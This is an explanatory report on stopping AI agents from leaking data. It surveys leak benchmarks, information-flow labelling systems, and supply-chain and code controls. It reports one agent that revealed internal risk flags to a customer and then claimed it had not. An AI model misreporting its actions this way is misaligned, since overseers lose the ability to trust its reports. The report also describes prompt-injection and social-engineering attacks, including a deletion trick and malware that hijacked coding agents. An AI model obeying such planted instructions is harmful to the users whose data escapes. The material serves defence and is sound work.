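These rates overstate how often agents leak in ordinary work. The researchers worded the requests to tempt agents into oversharing, and kept only tasks on which another agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, had already leaked. They also didn't show the agents the privacy rules. The comparison between agents is more informative. All twelve completed at least 93% of the tasks, so the agents that leaked less didn't do so by leaving work undone. The software around the model also mattered. Opus 5 leaked on 11 percentage points more tasks in OpenClaw than in Claude Code.

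On average, the agents leaked 84.7% of protected personal preferences and 76.5% of booking details, but only 29.4% of social security numbers and 17.1% of credit card details. They leaked less of the data that a pattern scanner can recognise. A scanner is still worth having, because leaking about one in six credit card details is unacceptable, but it won't help much with preferences and bookings.

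### Retries and voting

Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked on 32.5% of tasks in the first run and on 46.0% at least once in five runs. If every run had an independent 32.5% chance of leaking, the second figure would be about 86% (1 − 0.675⁵). Across the twelve agents, the extra runs added only about 4 to 19 percentage points, although the worst agents had little room to get worse.

This suggests that failures cluster in particular tasks. If Opus 5 leaked as often in the later runs as in the first, it averaged about 1.6 leaks per task over five runs. All of those leaks occurred in 46% of the tasks, so those tasks averaged about 3.5 leaks each.

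A crude model in which 54% of tasks never leak and the rest leak on 71% of runs roughly reproduces both of the agent's figures. In this model, a clean trial run is useful evidence for a deployer because it lowers the chance of a leak on the next run of the same task from 32.5% to about 14%. If every task had the same risk and runs were independent, a clean run wouldn't change that chance. Retries are still dangerous when each one sends something, because a clean second email doesn't undo a leak in the first.

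Voting across drafts can increase leaks when the risk is concentrated in some tasks. Suppose the agent writes five drafts, each task has one sensitive detail, and the gateway lets the detail through if at least three drafts include it. If the risk were the same on every task and independent between drafts, voting would cut the leak rate from 32.5% to 20%. In the clustered model it raises the rate to 39%, because most drafts make the same mistake on the risky tasks. Requiring all five drafts to include a detail would lower the rate to 8%, but it would also remove useful details that a single draft omitted. A real agent probably leaks every time on some tasks, and even a unanimous vote wouldn't stop those leaks. The laboratory would do better to add a check that uses information the agent didn't use, such as the list of permitted contacts.

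### Knowing a rule and following it

The agents in AgentCIScope might have done better if they had seen the rules, but an agent can know a rule and still break it. In June 2026 the AI safety institutes of Korea and Singapore reported a test of three unnamed models on 12 workplace tasks with no attacker (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*). Each institute ran each model ten times on each task, for a total of 720 runs.

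The researchers distinguish several ways an agent can fail. It may lack data awareness and not notice that a string in a handover file is a password. It may recognise the information but misjudge the audience, for example by sending an outside company the internal notes about suing it. Or it may violate an explicit policy. They also count reading or sharing more than the task needs, and opening systems outside the task. A check on outgoing messages would miss some of these last two failures, because an agent can read a file it shouldn't and send nothing.

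The agents usually protected passwords and access keys, but did worse when a customer pressed them or when it was less obvious who should see the information. In one task, a customer whose laptop order is late demands the supplier's name and prices. In Singapore's runs, two of the models met every criterion for handling the delivery query but broke at least one safety criterion in all ten runs. The third model met every safety criterion. Over whole sets of six tasks, 15.0% to 58.3% of runs were both fully correct and fully safe, depending on the model, the tasks and the institute.

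In a refund task, one agent wrote in its reasoning that it must not share internal risk flags with the customer. It then put the flags in its message to the customer and reported that it hadn't revealed them. A gateway should therefore check the message itself and ignore the agent's account of what it sent.

The institutes' scoring method would also be useful at a gateway. They used a language model to score the runs, but asked it narrow questions, such as whether any email disclosed an API key (a password for software), rather than whether an email disclosed "sensitive information". Human reviewers agreed with the model on 99.3% of criteria in Singapore's sample and 95.6% in Korea's. A deployer could have a model check whether a message names a supplier. This leaves more of the contextual judgement to the person who writes the questions, and it won't catch a leak that nobody thought to ask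 about.

### Messages between agents

If the laboratory splits a job among several agents, restricted data can spread between them before any message leaves the laboratory. El Yagoubi and colleagues ran 1,000 scenarios on five models from the GPT-4o generation, once with a single agent and once with a coordinator and a worker. The final output leaked in 43.2% of single-agent runs and 27.2% of two-agent runs, but the messages between the two agents leaked in 68.8% of runs. In 2,076 of the 4,979 two-agent runs, the final output was clean but an internal channel leaked. A check on the final output alone would have missed about 60% of the two-agent runs with a leak.

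Under the benchmark's strict definition, an agent leaks data if it passes the second agent any sensitive field the task doesn't need, even if both agents belong to the same company. The typical scenario has 29 sensitive fields, of which the task needs three. How much a leak matters depends on who can read the messages and logs. It matters a good deal if another company runs the second agent, and perhaps little if both agents run on one locked machine. The leak rate also depends on the tasks. In a smaller test of four agent frameworks without attackers, agents leaked data to each other in 28–35% of runs.

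Filtering the final output did not reduce leaks in the internal messages, but a filter on the internal channels reduced leaks there from 31.5% to 2.4% in 120 scenarios. Task success fell from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because some agents needed the data that the filter removed. The filter used the benchmark's list of which fields each channel could carry, and the laboratory would have to write its own.

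### Trimming a tool call

Blocking the weather request would protect the user's diagnosis, but the user would get no forecast. The weather service needs only the city, so the gateway could remove everything else from the request. Shaw's system can strip an access key from a call, and Li and Xu extend the idea to personal data.

One experiment tested whether asking a model for restraint was enough to keep unnecessary personal data out of its tool calls. With an ordinary prompt, 81–88% of calls from three older models contained such data. Explicit privacy instructions reduced this to 36% for GPT-4o and 50% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only to 76% for Llama 3.3. The test used just 20 tasks, all chosen because they involved personal information.

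Their program, ToolMinimize, sits between the agent and the tool. It finds personal data in the arguments, works out which fields the tool needs, and then deletes, generalises, replaces or shortens the rest. It scores each call by multiplying three numbers for every item it finds and adding up the results:

privacy cost = sum of (sensitivity × exposure × necessity)

Sensitivity runs from 1 to 4. Exposure runs from 0.2 for a tool on the user's own device to 1.0 for an outside company with no data agreement. Despite its name, "necessity" is 1 when the tool doesn't need the item and 0 when it does. For the weather request, the hospital's name scores 4 and the street address and postcode score 3 each, for a total of 10. Replacing them with "New York, NY" brings the total to zero.

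On 307 calls from live models, the program reduced the average score for restricted data by 81–92%. But the score counts only data that the program detects, and anything it misses goes to the tool unchanged. The basic version found 43.5% of direct identifiers, such as phone numbers and email addresses, and adding name recognition raised this to 73.9%. The program also flagged 4 of 20 harmless calls and altered 2 of them. The basic version treats the whole body of an email as necessary, so it left in remarks about a user's job loss. In tests, adding a language model to judge each item fixed this but took about 0.8 seconds more per call.

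Li and Xu report that every rewritten call in the live test was still valid, but a valid call may not do what the user wanted. When they ran 20 tasks against simulated tools, 16 gave equivalent results. The other four were map requests from which the program had removed the address. Similarly, if the laboratory's gateway shortened a partner's address to a city name, the courier's software might accept the booking, and nobody would notice until the parcel failed to arrive. For fields like this, holding the call and asking a member of staff is safer.

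## Labels that follow data through an agent's work

Suppose client A's file records 14 micrograms of arsenic per litre of water, and the laboratory's agent writes to an outside partner that one of this week's samples was over the legal limit. The message contains no client name, figure or phrase from the file, so a pattern scanner has nothing to match. Even a language model that interprets the sentence correctly can't determine whether the information came from client A's file, which would make it a leak, or from a newspaper.

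Labels record where data came from, so the gateway doesn't have to recognise the data on its way out. Software around the model marks client A's file as confidential when the agent opens it, and gives the same mark to everything the agent makes from the file, however much the wording changes. The gateway then checks whether data with that mark may go to the destination. Computer scientists call this information-flow control.

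### Denning's lattice

The theory dates from 1976, when the computer scientist Dorothy Denning published a model in which every piece of data has a security class as its label. Data may flow from one class to another only if the destination ranks at least as high. The classes form a lattice, which here means an ordering where, for any two classes, one class is the lowest that ranks at least as high as both. That class is their join, written ⊔. When a program combines two pieces of data, the result gets the join of their labels.

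A label in a lattice can be the set of people who may read something, and such labels don't always rank one above another. Staff and client A may read client A's results, while staff and client B may read client B's, and neither label ranks above the other. A comparison of the two clients' results is safe to show only to people who may read both, so the join of the two labels contains only staff. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that can use reader sets like these. FIDES sends a message only if every recipient is in the message's reader set, which is almost exactly the laboratory's rule that a client's results go only to that client's contacts.

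Agents need labels for integrity as well as confidentiality. A confidentiality label limits who may receive the data, and an integrity label records how far the agent can trust the data's source. The laboratory can send a public web page to anyone, but the agent shouldn't rely on that page to decide whom the laboratory pays. Staff can act on a client's test result but may show it to very few people. When an agent combines data, the result takes the most restrictive confidentiality label and the lowest integrity label among its inputs.

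### The rule, worked by hand

Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, a paper from August 2026, give the rule in a form that is simple enough to apply on paper. Each value has a confidentiality label C and an integrity label I. Two pairs combine as follows:

(C₁, I₁) ⊔ (C₂, I₂) = (C₁ ⊔ C₂, I₁ ⊓ I₂)

The symbol ⊓, the meet, is the mirror image of the join: the highest label that ranks no higher than either. For a step that uses the inputs x₁ to xₙ, the checker calculates

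label(step) = pc ⊔ label(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(xₙ)

Here pc, short for "program counter", is the label of the decisions that led to the step. It starts as the label of the user's request. If the agent takes the step only when some condition holds, pc also includes the label of the data in that condition.

Every tool has a maximum secrecy that it may receive and a minimum trust that it requires. The checker admits a call only if both of these hold:

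C(step) ⊑ maximum secrecy of the tool

minimum trust of the tool ⊑ I(step)

The sign ⊑ means "ranks no higher than". Finally, the tool's result gets the step's label joined with a fixed label for that tool's output. A web search therefore returns untrusted data even if a trusted person chose the search terms.

Suppose the laboratory labels data as either public or confidential and as either trusted or untrusted, and a scientist's request counts as public and trusted. The agent reads client A's result from the database, whose output is labeled (confidential, trusted). It then fetches a web page about arsenic limits, which is labeled (public, untrusted). A summary that draws on both is (confidential, untrusted). The tool for emailing outside partners accepts only public data and requires trusted input, so the summary fails both tests. The table shows what happens to this and four other emails.

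| What the agent tries to send | Label | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed sentence from the scientist's request | (public, trusted) | Allow |
| Client A's result | (confidential, trusted) | Block, too secret |
| A paragraph from the web page | (public, untrusted) | Block, not trusted enough |
| A summary of the result and the page | (confidential, untrusted) | Block on both counts |
| The same fixed sentence, but only if the result is above 10 | (confidential, trusted) | Block, too secret |

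In the last row, the email's words are harmless, but a partner who knows about the arrangement learns something about the result when the email arrives. The condition depends on confidential data, so pc becomes confidential, and so does the email.

Blocking the web page is harder to defend, because the partner could have read it anyway. SPA applies a tool's trust requirement to all the inputs together, so untrusted text in the body of an email counts as much as an untrusted address. FIDES can require a trusted recipient and still accept an untrusted body, which would let this email through.

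### Keeping outsiders' text away from the planner

If the model that chooses the tool calls also reads every web page, all its later choices are untrusted. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces the usual solution to Simon Willison's "Dual LLM" pattern of 2023, in which one model plans and has access to the tools while an isolated model reads untrusted text. Prompt injection can still mislead the isolated model, but that model has no tools to act with.

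CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, has the planning model turn the user's request into a program before it reads any outside data. For the laboratory, the program might fetch a supplier's quotation, have the isolated model extract the price, and place the order if the price is below €400. An instruction hidden in the quotation could make the isolated model return a false price, but it couldn't add a step that emails client A's results to the supplier, because the program is already written.

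Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that ordinary security software can analyse such a program before it runs. This assumes that the tools have recognisable meanings, such as "send email", and don't just click on parts of a screen. CaMeL also records where each value came from and who may receive it, and each tool has a policy based on those records. Girrens and Wang note that such policies can express rules that a simple comparison of labels can't, but the protection depends on somebody writing every tool's policy correctly.

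In FIDES, the planner chooses each call after getting the result of the previous one, instead of committing to a program in advance. If a result would make the planner's context more secret or less trusted, FIDES stores it in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. The planner can then issue a call to send the variable's contents to the laboratory manager without the contents entering its context.

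When the planner needs information about the contents, it can query an isolated model and restrict the answer to a fixed form, such as yes or no. FIDES records this form in the answer's label, so a deployer can let an untrusted yes or no influence an order while barring untrusted free text. The supplier who wrote the quotation could still cause a wrong "yes", but couldn't fit a new instruction into it.

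Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, messaging, travel and banking tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data that tools return. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack. It also completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic planner when using OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 16% more with o1, though newer models have since overtaken both. With the policy checks switched off, the extra work of handling the variables that hide data reduced performance by 6.3%.

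FIDES doesn't stop every indirect leak. Someone who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may be able to infer something about the secret data that influenced those calls. Costa and colleagues accept this because a rule against all such inferences would forbid almost any publicly visible call once the agent had read something secret.

### Checking the whole plan in advance

SPA enforces more of the rule than FIDES does, including the part about decisions. Its planner writes one complete plan for each request, in a language with only six kinds of step. The checker works out every label before any tool runs, and if one call fails the check, the agent does nothing. The planner can't try again, because an attacker might benefit if the planner could revise a forbidden plan until it passed.

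SPA also keeps labels from one request to the next. Girrens and Wang describe a user who asks an agent on Monday to save the details of an invoice and on Tuesday to pay it. An attacker's account number in the invoice is dangerous even without a hidden instruction. SPA stores the number with its untrusted label and shows Tuesday's planner only a description of the stored data. The payment tool then rejects the number on Tuesday, as it would have on Monday.

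Girrens and Wang ran SPA on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, using the small model GPT-5.4 nano, and made 949 attack runs. Attackers succeeded in four of those runs (0.4%) without the label checks and in none with them. But the checks also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed when nobody was attacking from 53.0% to 29.0%, a drop of nearly half.

Most of the protection in this test came from writing the plan before reading any outside data. This result probably understates how much labels help, because the attacks mostly relied on planted instructions. The test provided much less evidence about planted values, such as a false account number stored in the agent's memory. Girrens and Wang also built a version in which each task takes several requests. In that version, the checks lowered task completion from 62.5% to 35.3% and attack success from 0.3% to 0.2%.

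About 53% of the single-request runs with labels ended because the checker rejected the plan. Usually the plan passed something from an untrusted source to a tool that required trusted input. Paying a genuine invoice follows the same pattern, as do many other jobs businesses want agents to do.

### When outsiders simply ask

An outsider can also get secrets out of an agent without planting any instructions. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical woman who wants her ex-husband's mental health diagnosis from an agent that legitimately holds it. She shares a page of true and false entries about him and asks the agent to delete the false ones. The agent writes nothing confidential, but only the true entries remain. This trick revealed 75.6% of the sensitive items when used against an agent with detailed instructions to verify identities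 and obtain consent.

Their system, FlowSeal, labels each record with its owner, using facts such as an email's sender or a document's access list. Code outside the model intercepts everything the agent tries to write or share. If the destination isn't already approved, a separate model receives the protected records and the proposed output and answers only "safe" or "blocked". This second model doesn't see the conversation in which the outsider made the request sound innocent. With FlowSeal, the deletion trick revealed 2.3% of the sensitive items, and across eight attacks the figure ranged from 0% to 3.3%.

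FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless requests. The most useful of the prompt-based defences completed 75.9%, but the deletion trick got 54.7% of the sensitive items past that defence. The small gap in completion rates understates how much usefulness FlowSeal gives up, because the harmless requests didn't call for any confidential data. When the person concerned was willing to consent to sharing, FlowSeal delivered the information in only 32.7% of cases, compared with 61% to 86% for the other defences tested.

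Shim and colleagues attribute this to the agent asking for consent less often. It made an average of 0.71 requests per run, while agents with the other defences made about one, so less frequent requests can explain only part of the gap. This is the more worrying figure for a laboratory that has to send confidential results to the right people.

### Tracing a flow afterwards

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which checks the record of a finished run for three ways that data from an untrusted source can affect a sensitive action.

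The agent may have copied or reworded the data, so NeuroTaint searches for marker strings and shared text, then compares meanings, both for whole documents and for short pieces of them. The data may also have influenced a decision without its text reappearing, as when a poisoned search result contains an instruction to submit the agent's findings to an attacker's website. For these cases, NeuroTaint uses a model to judge whether the agent would still have made the same call if the search result had been neutral. The agent may also have saved the data and used it days later, so NeuroTaint stores the labels alongside the agent's memories.

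The researchers tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, their own set of 400 scenarios, half of which contain a real flow from an untrusted source to a sensitive action. It found 187 of the 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms. A detector based on FIDES found 108 flows and raised 106 false alarms. The comparison is a little unfair to FIDES, because a system meant to prevent leaks has good reason to treat any possible route as a flow. The benchmark also concentrates on the kinds of flow that NeuroTaint was designed to find.

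When the agent ran Claude Opus 4.6 instead of the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, NeuroTaint detected only 54.7% of the flows. Cai and colleagues think the stronger model refused some of the attacks, which would have left nothing to detect in those cases. Because NeuroTaint doesn't interrupt the agent, it doesn't make tasks fail, but it can't stop leaks either. The laboratory could use it to find out how a result escaped or which of its labels were missing.

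### Why labels spread

In an ordinary program, software can track each value separately. If one line copies a client's name and the next adds two prices, the total doesn't need the name's label. A language model mixes everything it reads, and nobody can yet reliably tell which parts affected an answer. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, the only safe assumption is that the model's output has the labels of all its inputs.

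Labels therefore accumulate during a session, which researchers call label creep or label explosion. If the laboratory's agent reads client A's results, client B's results and a supplier's website in the same session, only staff may then read its output, and tools that require trusted input will reject that output. The agent can't email either client or order gloves. *APPA* (2026) proves that each new item can only tighten such a session's label or leave it unchanged, until further reading has no effect.

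When Shim and colleagues replaced the model that clears outgoing messages in FlowSeal with a rule that always blocked them, leaks in one attack stayed low, at 1.3%, but the agent completed none of the harmless requests. No recipient in the test was approved and nobody answered the agent's requests for consent, so the agent had no other way to send a message.

Dividing the work among several agents can slow the spread of labels. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, without running any language models. Their simulated agents kept the label of everything they received, and the researchers measured the share of tool calls that either introduced a high-secrecy label or ran under one. In tasks of 20 calls, four of them sensitive, that share was about five percentage points higher when every message went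 through a coordinator than when agents sent messages directly.

Using more agents also helped, because each one's memory acts as a separate compartment. But five agents that can all message one another have 10 links to monitor, and 20 agents have 190. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents reduced the spread in every layout. The laboratory could do this by having one agent handle clients' results and another buy gloves. Even the best layout still left some calls under a high-secrecy label, because a task that needs secret data at one step often needs something derived from it at the next. Gregory and colleagues conclude that agents also need a way to remove labels.

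### Ways to loosen the labels

Variables and isolated models keep the planner's context clean, but they make the planner less flexible because it can't respond to something it hasn't read. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to complete today's tasks from a to-do list, which the agent can't plan without knowing what is on the list. Isolation also doesn't remove the data's labels. In SPA, an isolated model's summary of a secret file is as secret as the file.

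Finer labels would keep client A's label off the glove order. *AgentKernel* (2026) labels each item in an agent's memory instead of the whole session. The software then has to work out which sources each item came from. An attacker can write text that obscures where an item came from, and if the software misses a source, the item's label will be too permissive. A single label for the session avoids that error but makes an interactive agent nearly useless.

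Another proposal is to grade labels by how much an output reveals about each input. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests estimating this by removing or altering an input and measuring how the agent's actions change. Costa and colleagues mention a related method that finds the inputs that influenced an answer and regenerates the answer from those alone. The new answer then needs only the labels of those inputs.

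Graded labels provide less certainty, and small disclosures add up. Ten yes-or-no answers can pick out one value from 1,024. For example, if client A's arsenic level is a whole number from 0 to 1,023, a partner who may ask the agent whether it is above any figure the partner chooses can find it in ten questions. A gateway that permits small disclosures therefore needs to keep a running total for each recipient, as it does for bulk data.

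The remaining option is to approve exceptions. Declassification removes or lowers a secrecy label, for example when a scientist approves the release of client A's report to client A. Endorsement lets the agent use a particular piece of untrusted data for a stated purpose. For example, the laboratory could endorse the account number on an invoice after matching it with the supplier register.

A mistake in an exception undoes the protection, so it matters who or what grants exceptions. FlowSeal leaves the decision to its isolated model, and its mathematical guarantee doesn't cover that model's errors. In *SafeFlow* (2026), a model may point to evidence for a release, but its explanation alone can't authorise the release. *APPA* allows only relabelling methods registered in advance, although a badly designed method can still give data too permissive a label. A person can approve each release,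 but Costa and colleagues warn that people tire of confirmation requests. They also describe a policy that lets confidential data out only if no untrusted text influenced the decision, which makes it harder for an attacker to trigger an exception.

The account number is a good case for endorsement because ordinary software can compare it with the register, so no model or employee has to judge it. Few confidential reports can be checked so easily. For the rest, the laboratory can at least limit the exception to one version of one report for one client, so that an error doesn't make everything else about the client public.

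### Missing and mistaken labels

A person or a program has to assign the first label. By default, FIDES treats the user's message as public and trusted. If a scientist pastes client A's results into a request, the system will wrongly label those results, and everything derived from them, as public. The deployer could mark all staff messages as confidential, but then even a routine order could be blocked. Scanning incoming messages with a content detector would help, but any confidential data it missed would still be labeled public.

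The tools' labels have the same problem. Girrens and Wang assume that the deployer has set each tool's limits correctly, and a mistake there can let an unsafe transfer through or block a safe one. An integrity label also doesn't establish that data is true. If an instrument in the laboratory is faulty, its wrong results are still labelled as trusted.

Labels also need protection from the agent and from anyone who takes control of it, since changing "confidential" to "public" is easier than disguising a secret. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works related to tracing what agents do and found that few reported records that would reveal tampering. The laboratory should keep its labels somewhere the agent can't write. But once a file is sent to a partner's computer, its label protects it only if the partner's software enforces the label.

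## Restricting the code an agent may fetch, run or send

Code is the hardest payload to separate from ability because, unlike a client's test result, it acts when the agent runs it. Suppose the laboratory takes away the agent's email tool but lets it run Python. The agent can still write a short script that connects to a mail server and sends email. An agent that may run any code can rebuild most of the tools its deployer denied it, unless something outside the code, such as a blocked network connection, prevents this.

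Export law classifies software as it does other items. For a deployer, a rule about code also partly controls what the agent can do, because approving a program that sends mail lets the agent send mail.

### Why no scanner can be perfect

No scanner can read any program and always determine correctly whether it is harmful. Cohen (1984) proved that this is impossible even for one kind of harmful program, the virus, which copies itself into other programs. Cohen sets out the argument in *Cure of Computer Viruses*. Suppose D is a perfect virus detector. A virus writer could then build a program that runs D on its own text, does nothing if D classifies it as a virus, and infects other programs if D doesn't. D is wrong in both cases, so it can't be perfect.

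The proof shows that every detector must fail on some program, but it doesn't show how often detectors fail on the programs people actually write. A scanner can still be right 99% of the time. A checker can catch every virus if it is allowed to reject some harmless programs too, and the simplest way to build one is to accept only code that somebody has already approved.

Cohen found that only three kinds of system could potentially be protected: those with no sharing, those that limit sharing and how far information can spread, and those that can't run general-purpose programs. Only limited sharing seemed practical in 1984. Giving up general-purpose programs is more realistic for some agents today, such as those that plan in SPA's restricted language. That restriction can't work for a coding agent, which has to write general-purpose programs.

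### The attack on Nx

Programmers build most software partly from packages, ready-made code that they download from public registries. The main registries are npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a programming tool on npm with about four million downloads a week. GitLab's *CVE-2025-10894* (2025), an entry in a database of security flaws, records that these versions searched the victim's files for credentials and posted them on the code-sharing site GitHub under the victim's account.

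The malware also tried to use AI agents already on the victim's machine, including Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, to help steal data. It bypassed the agents' built-in protections, according to JFrog's *Nx Supply Chain Attack Targets AI Tool Users* (2025). A deployer who worries only about what the agent might install can overlook this danger. Any program that can start the agent may also be able to use its permissions. The malware's use of GitHub is also hard for a gateway to block, since many companies let their agents send code there.

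### Approved sources and versions

The laboratory's gateway can block packages that don't come from approved registries. This keeps out files from unknown websites, but the registries also carry malware. In one campaign, attackers published eight malicious npm packages from August 2023 onwards, which had been downloaded 40,000 times by October 2026 (Arghire, *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads*, 2026).

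A company's own marketplace can fail in the same way. On 29 October 2026, the marketplace of the code editor Cursor offered a tampered Claude Code extension for about 11 hours, according to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026). *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the extension gathered information about the victim's machine and tried to open a remote connection to it. An Anthropic employee said the versions on Anthropic's own channels were unaffected.

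A list of approved individual packages is stricter. It also guards against a mistake peculiar to language models, which sometimes invent plausible package names that attackers can then register. The list still works if someone misleads the agent. In another case from October 2026, an instruction file in a Downloads folder was written to get OpenAI's Codex to install a malicious package. Even if such a file persuades the agent, a gateway with an approved list will refuse any package that isn't on it.

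The laboratory's own rule is stricter still, because it approves exact files by their digital fingerprints. A match shows that the agent is installing the file staff approved, but it doesn't reveal anything they overlooked. Staff also have to approve every update and every package the file depends on. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) proposes collections of modules that people have certified, which could save each company from repeating this work.

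Staff also have to decide how new a package version should be. Coding agents often choose old versions, which may have known flaws. *YUL* (2026) describes a program that rejects old versions and makes the agent try again with the latest release. OpenAI has done nearly the opposite by setting a minimum age for new packages.

Waiting a day before installing new package versions would have kept out all the malicious code published in an attack on TanStack, a popular set of JavaScript packages. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages within six minutes, and an outside researcher detected them within 20 minutes, according to Linsley's *Postmortem* (2026). OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the malware reached two employees' devices, which hadn't yet received the new settings that would have blocked it.

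Waiting helps only if somebody finds the malware in the meantime. A one-day wait would have been enough for the Cursor extension but not for the three-year npm campaign. Waiting also delays urgent security fixes, so staff need a way to approve those early.

### Signatures and provenance

A publisher can sign a package the way the laboratory signs a declaration, so the gateway can check whose key signed it. Build provenance adds a signed record of how the package was made. Under SLSA, a widely used framework, this record identifies the build system, the build instructions and the components used. The gateway can then reject a package that didn't come from the expected source code and build system.

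Neither check shows that the code is safe. In August 2026, attackers published ten malicious versions of a package called OpenAPI React Query Codegen, and Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that all ten had valid provenance. In the TanStack attack, the attackers abused permissions that the project's automated release process already had, without stealing any npm credentials, according to InfoQ (2026). Provenance can correctly identify the usual build system even when an attacker controls what it builds.

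Agents rarely look at these records. Shan (2026), in *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, gave three models copies of six research programs and asked them to install the software. Some copies came with signatures, provenance records, a list of components or a statement of the project's official channels. Some of the signatures and provenance records came from the wrong party. An agent opened any of this material before deciding whether to install the software in only 9 of 1,920 trials, and no agent ran a command to verify anything.

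All nine cases came from Claude Sonnet 5, in 360 trials. A small open model ran 1,200 of the other trials, so the overall rate of 0.5% is a poor guide to stronger models. But in a supplementary test, Claude Fable 5 opened nothing in 50 trials, GPT-5.6 opened nothing in 72, and Kimi K2.6 opened something once in 72. Newer versions of these models may be more careful. Asking for approval before each command didn't help either. However, a script granted every request, so the experiment doesn't show what a human reviewer would have done.

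Shan concludes that the program running the agent should do the checking. For the laboratory, the gateway should therefore verify every package before the agent can install it. But many projects publish nothing to verify. In an earlier sample of 30 research software projects, Shan found two with signed releases and one with a provenance record, so a gateway that required provenance would have rejected the other 29.

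### Scanning for malware and secrets

A malware scanner compares a package with known malicious code or uses a trained model to look for suspicious features. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) reports field tests of one such scanner, which checked 91,949 packages from PyPI over 37 days, or about 2,485 a day. It found an average of 2.48 malicious packages and raised two false alarms a day. About one package in a thousand was a confirmed threat, and more than half of the alarms were correct.

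That is much better than the invented reagent example, where only one stop in twelve was correct. The main reason is that the researchers tuned the detector to flag only 0.1% of harmless packages. For a large company that used 1,596 packages, they accepted a false-alarm rate of 10% to catch more malware. This still produced only 1.24 false alarms a day, because the company had far fewer packages to scan. At 10%, the PyPI scan would have produced nearly 250 a day.

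These are good results, and the laboratory could easily review one or two alarms a day. But the field tests count only the malware the detector found, so they don't measure how much it missed. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (2026) also notes that studies of existing detectors have found high false-alarm rates, so a deployer shouldn't assume another product will do as well.

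The agent also sends code, for example when it saves its work in a shared repository. Programmers sometimes leave passwords and access keys in their code, and an agent can copy these with the rest of the code. A secret scanner searches code for text that matches set patterns and for long, random-looking strings. It can miss a password made of ordinary words or an encrypted key.

Scanning should cover stored code as well as outgoing code. The malware at OpenAI took a limited number of credentials from code repositories that the two employees could access. Those repositories also contained the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps. The company found no evidence of misuse but replaced the certificates as a precaution, and Mac users had to update their apps. Staff who find a key in a repository should cancel it as well as delete it, since older versions of the code may still contain it.

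### Trial runs and isolation

The laboratory can also run a new package in a sandbox, an isolated environment with fake credentials, and record which files it opens and which computers it tries to contact. This can expose malware that no scanner recognises. But a trial run shows only what the code did on that occasion, and some malware waits for a particular date or event. No algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it contains such a trigger, as Selcuk, Orhan and Batur explain in a review of the theory.

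A later version of a file can also differ from the one that passed the test. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* described attackers who copied "skills", add-ons for AI agents, and only later added code that steals credentials. Even a properly run test of the first version would have found nothing. The gateway therefore has to tie each test result to a fingerprint of the tested file and repeat the test whenever the file changes.

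Isolation can make software fail for reasons unrelated to malice. Shan's containers had no network access, and 1,214 of 1,779 installation commands failed, nearly always because the software needed other packages that the container couldn't download. The laboratory can avoid most of these failures by keeping a local store of approved packages inside the sandbox.

The checks on downloads don't cover code that the agent writes itself. If Python is on the approved list, the agent can run a Python script that nobody has seen. For such scripts, permanent isolation is more useful than a trial run. The agent can analyse instrument data in a container that has no credentials or network connection, and send the results out through the gateway. A faulty or malicious script could still corrupt the results, but it couldn't email them to anyone.

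### Limits on outgoing volume

A model's weights are among the most valuable files an AI company has, because someone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The weights are also very large, so a company can protect them by limiting how fast any data leaves, without having to recognise the weights in the traffic. In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had begun limiting how fast data could leave the computing environments that hold its models' weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls these limits preliminary and experimental. If someone tries to copy the weights out, the unusual traffic can trigger an alarm, and a low enough limit gives security staff time to respond.

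A limit on outgoing data is a payload control based only on quantity. A thief can't get around it by renaming or encrypting the file, or by splitting it if the limit covers the total. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) note in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB.

The minimum time to copy a file is:

time in seconds = 8 × file size in bytes ÷ limit in bits per second

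A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would be a file of two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. The table compares it with some smaller payloads.

| Payload | Fast line, 10 gigabits a second | Limit of 10 megabits a second | Limit of 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights, 2 TB | 27 minutes | 18.5 days | 185 days |
| Code repository, 1 GB | 0.8 seconds | 13 minutes | 2.2 hours |
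| A client's results, 1 MB | Under a millisecond | 0.8 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Access key, 40 bytes | Under a millisecond | Under a millisecond | Under a millisecond |

The limit has to leave room for legitimate traffic. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending AI companies against the most capable states, would enforce the limit in hardware so that it holds even if nobody detects the theft. Transfers above the limit would have to travel on encrypted physical media. The draft acknowledges that this approach depends on the weights being much larger than the outputs that need to leave.

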